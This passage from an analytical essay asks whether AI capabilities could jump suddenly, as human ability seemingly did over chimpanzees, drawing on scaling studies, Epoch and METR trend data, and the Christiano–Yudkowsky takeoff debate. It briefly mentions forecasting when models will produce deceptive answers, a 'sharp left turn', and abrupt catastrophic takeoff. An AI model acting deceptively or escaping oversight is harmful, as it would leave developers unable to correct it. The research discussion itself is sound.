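Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly, as long as it learns many small skills at different times, because the individual jumps average out. Overall ability would jump only if the model learned many skills at once, or if one skill made many others possible. Du and colleagues found the same tipping point on four tests, which is weak evidence that a model can learn skills together, but two of those tests are close counterparts of the other two.

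### Can a jump be foreseen?

If the likelihood of a right answer rises before the score does, it might serve as an early warning. In 2022 some AI safety researchers proposed using such likelihoods to anticipate a "sharp left turn", a sudden and broad gain in ability that safety methods might not keep up with. Developers would measure how likely small models were to produce, say, a deceptive answer. They would treat a steady rise as a warning that such behaviour was coming, even if the models never gave a deceptive answer, but the method wasn't meant to predict when.

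Critics asked where on a smooth line the jump should occur, and whether the lines looked different for tasks that never showed a jump. A rising likelihood of the right answer can also mislead, because on some multiple-choice tasks the likelihoods of right and wrong answers rose together and separated only when training compute passed about 10^22 operations.

Another objection drew on human evolution. An observer who tried to foresee humans by measuring how likely a chimpanzee was to invent algebra would have found a probability of practically zero. The measurement would have given no warning, even though humans and chimpanzees are closely related.

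The objection is strong for animals, because an observer can only wait for behaviour that never comes, but it is weaker for language models. A developer can write down a proof in algebra and calculate the probability a model assigns to each token. The developer can then measure even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of the model producing that proof, and track how the chance grows from one model to the next. But the developer has to know what to test for. Nobody watching chimpanzees would have known to test for algebra, and an AI's most important new ability may be equally hard to specify in advance.

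Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning, or extra training on examples of one task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than usual. With more examples, it appears in still weaker models. They finetuned weak models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it back to almost no data to predict the loss at which ordinary models should acquire the ability. The curve was based on models with up to 3 billion parameters and checked against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared.

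However, the method could only forecast results for models trained with up to about four times as much compute on MMLU and the word problems, and about twice as much on the other two tests. If experience grows along with size, a hominid-sized step means tripling both a model's parameters and its training text, which takes nine times the compute, so even the best forecasts reached less than one step ahead. The margin of error, 0.1 nats, was also wide. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text would gain slightly less than that from such a step.

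Snell and colleagues also predicted, but couldn't check, that a larger model of the same kind as LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed on a difficult programming test at about 325 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of the test's problems.

Looking inside a model can give more precise warning of a new ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. In each one, an attention head that attends to the previous token formed before the model learned to continue repeated patterns. The timing of the first event closely predicted the timing of the second (rank correlation 0.977), typically about 15% of the training run in advance. This works only for abilities whose precursors researchers have already identified, so it can't warn of the unexpected abilities that people worry about most.

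### Moon landings as an all-or-nothing test

Schaeffer's argument also applies to the human side of the analogy, although this is an inference that the machine learning studies did not test. People often cite achievements like the moon landings to show how far humans are ahead of chimpanzees. A moon landing is like an exact-match score on a very long answer, because every step has to be right. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps and any error causes failure. With 99% reliability at each step, the chance of success is 0.004%. With 99.9% it is 37%, and with 99.99% it is 90%. A species could therefore improve steadily at the individual steps for a very long time and still almost always fail at the whole task.

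So the apparent human leap may be partly an effect of the metric. Nobody has measured *p* for *Australopithecus*, so the size of that effect is unknown. The model also ignores that people check each other's work and correct mistakes, which makes long projects much easier than the formula implies. And some steps may require an ability that chimpanzees lack altogether, such as grammatical language. Their *p* for those steps would be zero, and no choice of metric would smooth out the change from zero to a positive value. The attention patterns in the Pythia models are a small-scale example of such a missing ability.

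Since human brains have shrunk since the Pleistocene, the last gains in reliability before 1969 probably came from accumulated knowledge and organisation.

A leap can matter even if it comes from the choice of metric. Snell and colleagues note that in many practical and policy-relevant settings, the metric people care about may be discontinuous. A rocket that completes 99% of its journey has not landed, and an AI system that can carry out all but one step of a cyberattack is much less dangerous than one that can carry out every step. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no studies on whether human judgement has similar thresholds. If it does, our sense that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees could come from the same all-or-nothing scoring.

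It might be fairer to compare species by the longest task each can complete half the time. If any error ruins the task, that is about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the longest task about ten times as long. On the moon landing, however, the same improvement turns near-certain failure into a reasonable chance of success.

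## Has AI progress leapt as human ability did, and would a smooth record refute the analogy?

Scaling experiments hold a design fixed, but the human leap was in what people could do. The closest counterpart in AI is the record of what the best systems could do over time, whatever their design.

### How large were the jumps?

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The highest score so far rose by about six points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year.

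In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), gives the earlier high as 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is roughly four months of progress at the recent rate, and the trend alone predicted a rise of more than a point for each month between the two releases. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the 167.9 projected for its release date from Epoch's September data, at the very top of the 90% prediction interval.

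| Jump | Height above trend | Earlier rate | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 4.0 points | 6.4 points a year | about 8 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 6.1 points | 14.2 points a year | about 5 months |
| Chess programs, 2007 | – | – | a bit over 5 years |

The AI figure in the second row is the less certain of the two. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, and GPT-4's score fell from 126 to 122 between the September and November versions, so some of the six points could come from the refitting.

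Both jumps are far smaller than ten years of progress at the previous pace, a size that AI Impacts found to be rare in any technology. But a ten-year jump would be almost impossible in a field moving this fast. The measure compares each step with the pace just before it, so even a large step looks small when the trend is rapid. On Epoch's index, a ten-year jump would be about 142 points, four times the distance from GPT-4 to the record of June 2026.

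It also misses changes of pace. By June 2026 the record was nearly three years ahead of the trend from before reasoning models, although no single release had contributed more than about eight months of that lead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern on three of four measures, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep.

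METR uses a measure closer to practical ability, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In its original data, METR (2026) found a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, with this length doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. At the old pace they would have reached about seven hours, so they were roughly 13 months ahead of it. At the new pace, a jump equal to ten years of progress would mean 33 doublings at once, to tasks that take skilled humans some 30 million years.

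These lengths are rough. The trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes, and the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

The sharpest rise is on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, so more than half the year's gain came in the step from those two models to Fable 5.2.

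This score is pass-or-fail and began near zero, where such scores exaggerate jumps most. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the moon landings, that a project succeeds only if every step does. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% then requires the error rate per step to fall to about a quarter of its initial value, however many steps there are. The rise from 21% to 41.3% requires it to fall by about 43%, or five months of progress at the year's average pace. This model of freelance work is crude, but under it the most abrupt-looking change in the record is much like the step on Epoch's index.

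Models also do better on tests than in jobs. Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

Companies have stronger models that they have not released, so a leap could happen before the public saw it. Anthropic has published scores for three of its unreleased models, which got 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on its in-house version of Epoch's index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Fable 5.2 has 179.4 on that scale, so Anthropic had a better model two months before it released Fable 5.2. METR, which examined the company's internal data, found that Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have improved by about 29 a year since.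 At the later rate, scores would have risen about seven points between August and November. They rose 10.5, which puts the newest model about six weeks ahead of that trend.

### How much of the gain came from size?

The argument from size alone requires that bigger networks caused this progress, and mostly they did not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments and generate training data.

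The clearest evidence comes from models with nearly equal loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from this later training and the shift to reasoning.

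Gains across the AI industry can be roughly divided among better methods, larger networks and more training text. Epoch AI measures better software by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. Globaia puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year. If capability depends on the product of the two, slightly more than half of the gain comes from methods. Developers who follow the Chinchilla advice divide the rest about equally between larger networks and more text, which leaves roughly a quarter for size. That figure is unreliable, since the two estimates come from different data and the best methods often work only at large scale. Size probably accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's gains in 2026,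 because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason the company's progress sped up.

So we would not have learned much about size even from a large jump in this record. The record is more relevant to Yudkowsky's 2013 idea that better algorithms raise the return on each additional unit of hardware, and the steeper trend since 2024 is at least compatible with that.

### What natural selection favoured

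In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano gave a reason to expect a smooth record of AI progress even if human ability did leap. He argued that evolution changes continuously on the narrow measure it is optimizing but can change extremely fast on others. Chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because selection never favoured technology in their ancestors. When selection in human ancestors began to favour abilities that technology also needs, usefulness rose sharply as a side effect. AI developers optimize for usefulness directly, so they should pick up the intermediate gains.

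The obvious objection is that selection always favours fitness, and technology has greatly increased human fitness. Christiano answered that selection cannot favour skills for their future value to distant descendants, and that it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if the group gains a great deal.

Suppose, he added, that selection had a 25% chance of producing a leap in this way even if intelligence itself improves gradually. The leap is then at most four times as likely if intelligence is inherently abrupt. Someone who initially thought gradual improvement four times as likely as abrupt improvement should therefore move at most to even odds. The human case can support the analogy less if Christiano's story is more plausible to begin with.

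In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to the essay and agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers optimize for generality. But he thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance by setting the human case aside because circumstances differ, then going back to assuming smoothness. Yudkowsky thought the human case still shows something about the space of possible designs. Natural selection added relatively few genes to an animal that already did well at chimpanzee tasks. If this produced a creature that could master so many new domains, he argued, there must be places in that space where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

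He also rejected the idea that a nearly finished design should have nearly the same effects as the finished one. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, added only a little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go.

This reply shows that a small change can have wide effects, which constrains theories of intelligence, but not that developers will make the whole change in a single step. They might find part of it early and sell that. Yudkowsky himself allowed that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters in training, follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did, at least for systems that are simply large stacks of transformers.

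Much then depends on whether developers find such changes early. Sceptics of Christiano's argument doubt that developers will always pursue every simple, powerful improvement. Researchers may spend years looking in the wrong direction while hardware gets cheaper, and when somebody finds the missing change, the accumulated gain arrives at once. Christiano's defenders answer that developers don't have to be clever for his argument to work, as long as they keep choosing the more useful systems, which natural selection never did.

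Reasoning models are the best test of this so far. The change was fairly simple, developers took years to exploit it, and it produced the larger of the two AI jumps in the table, but that jump was equal to only about eight months of earlier progress. The gains also seem to have come in the areas developers targeted. The three measures on which Epoch found an acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data there and could have missed one. Still, this looks more like Christiano's picture than like a sudden gain across every domain.

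### Learning from others

The leap may also have had less to do with individual brains than the analogy assumes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young to have been to school. Some tests measured physical skills, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools. Others measured social skills, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a gaze.

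| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children outperformed the apes only on the social tests. If a threefold larger brain improved every ability, they should have done better on both kinds of test. The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tests, and a toddler's brain still has much developing to do. Even so, the results suggest that an early human advantage lies in learning from other people.

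Such an advantage could produce a leap in ability without a sudden change in the brain. If each generation copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts ten generations on average. At 95% it lasts twenty, which gives people twice as long to improve it. A small gain in copying accuracy can therefore greatly increase what a population accumulates.

Language models train on humanity's accumulated writing before they do anything useful, so they start with most of what people took thousands of generations to collect. Yudkowsky considered one-time gains in his 2013 paper, and if culture was one, the human leap is a poor guide to what the next increase in an AI system's size will bring. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly concede that although language and science may have been critical thresholds for humans, there is no guarantee that either will be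 one for AI, which had some of both from the start.

They suggest that AI may be missing something else. Current systems have poor long-term memory and do not keep learning from experience as people do, and fixing this might make the other abilities "click". That is possible, and it would resemble the cultural explanation, since systems that keep what they learn could also pass it on. But it is a new hypothesis about machines, and the size of a chimpanzee's brain is very weak evidence for it.

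### Can smooth progress count against a threshold?

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their threshold argument to METR's curve. They accept that the curve has been roughly exponential but don't find this reassuring. In their comparison, hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to cover the rest. A smooth record would look the same whether the threshold was a month away or did not exist.

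Yudkowsky had argued more generally in 2021 that the world can do discontinuous things even though someone can always find a part of the process that was continuous. For example, an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, the pile was almost critical.

The defence is logically sound, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory of minds that gives a critical value, as the Chicago physicists' theory did. Their view is therefore compatible with a smooth loss curve or a broken one, and with a steady index or a jump of ten years. Since almost any record would fit it, a record that does fit is only weak evidence for it.

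A smooth record is still weak evidence against the analogy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone in 2021 gave even odds that a threshold lay somewhere in the next ten doublings of some measure of AI progress, with each doubling equally likely. After three doublings without a leap, the probability would fall from 50% to 41%. It would fall further if the first few doublings had seemed the most likely place for the threshold, and not at all if the threshold could only be in the last few. Steady progress gradually weakens the analogy, but only if its proponents say in advance where they expect the threshold to be.

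Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about one measurable thing, the growth of world output. Christiano expected output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought this plainly wrong, and expected output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so these predictions have barely been tested. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to settle a bet on them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in 2021 that the two sides may have no bet that resolves in time.

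The speed of AI research may provide an earlier test. Yudkowsky and Soares mention feedback loops as one cause of thresholds, and AI now does part of the work of improving AI. METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was running at about twice its earlier pace, and guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. This could be a one-time gain or the start of a loop. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, while its model gives four to five years if each gain speeds up the next.

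If AI made four or five years of progress in one year, that would be good evidence of a runaway process, but not for the brain-scaling argument, because hominids never redesigned their own brains. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2021 that humans have no experience with this kind of self-improvement.
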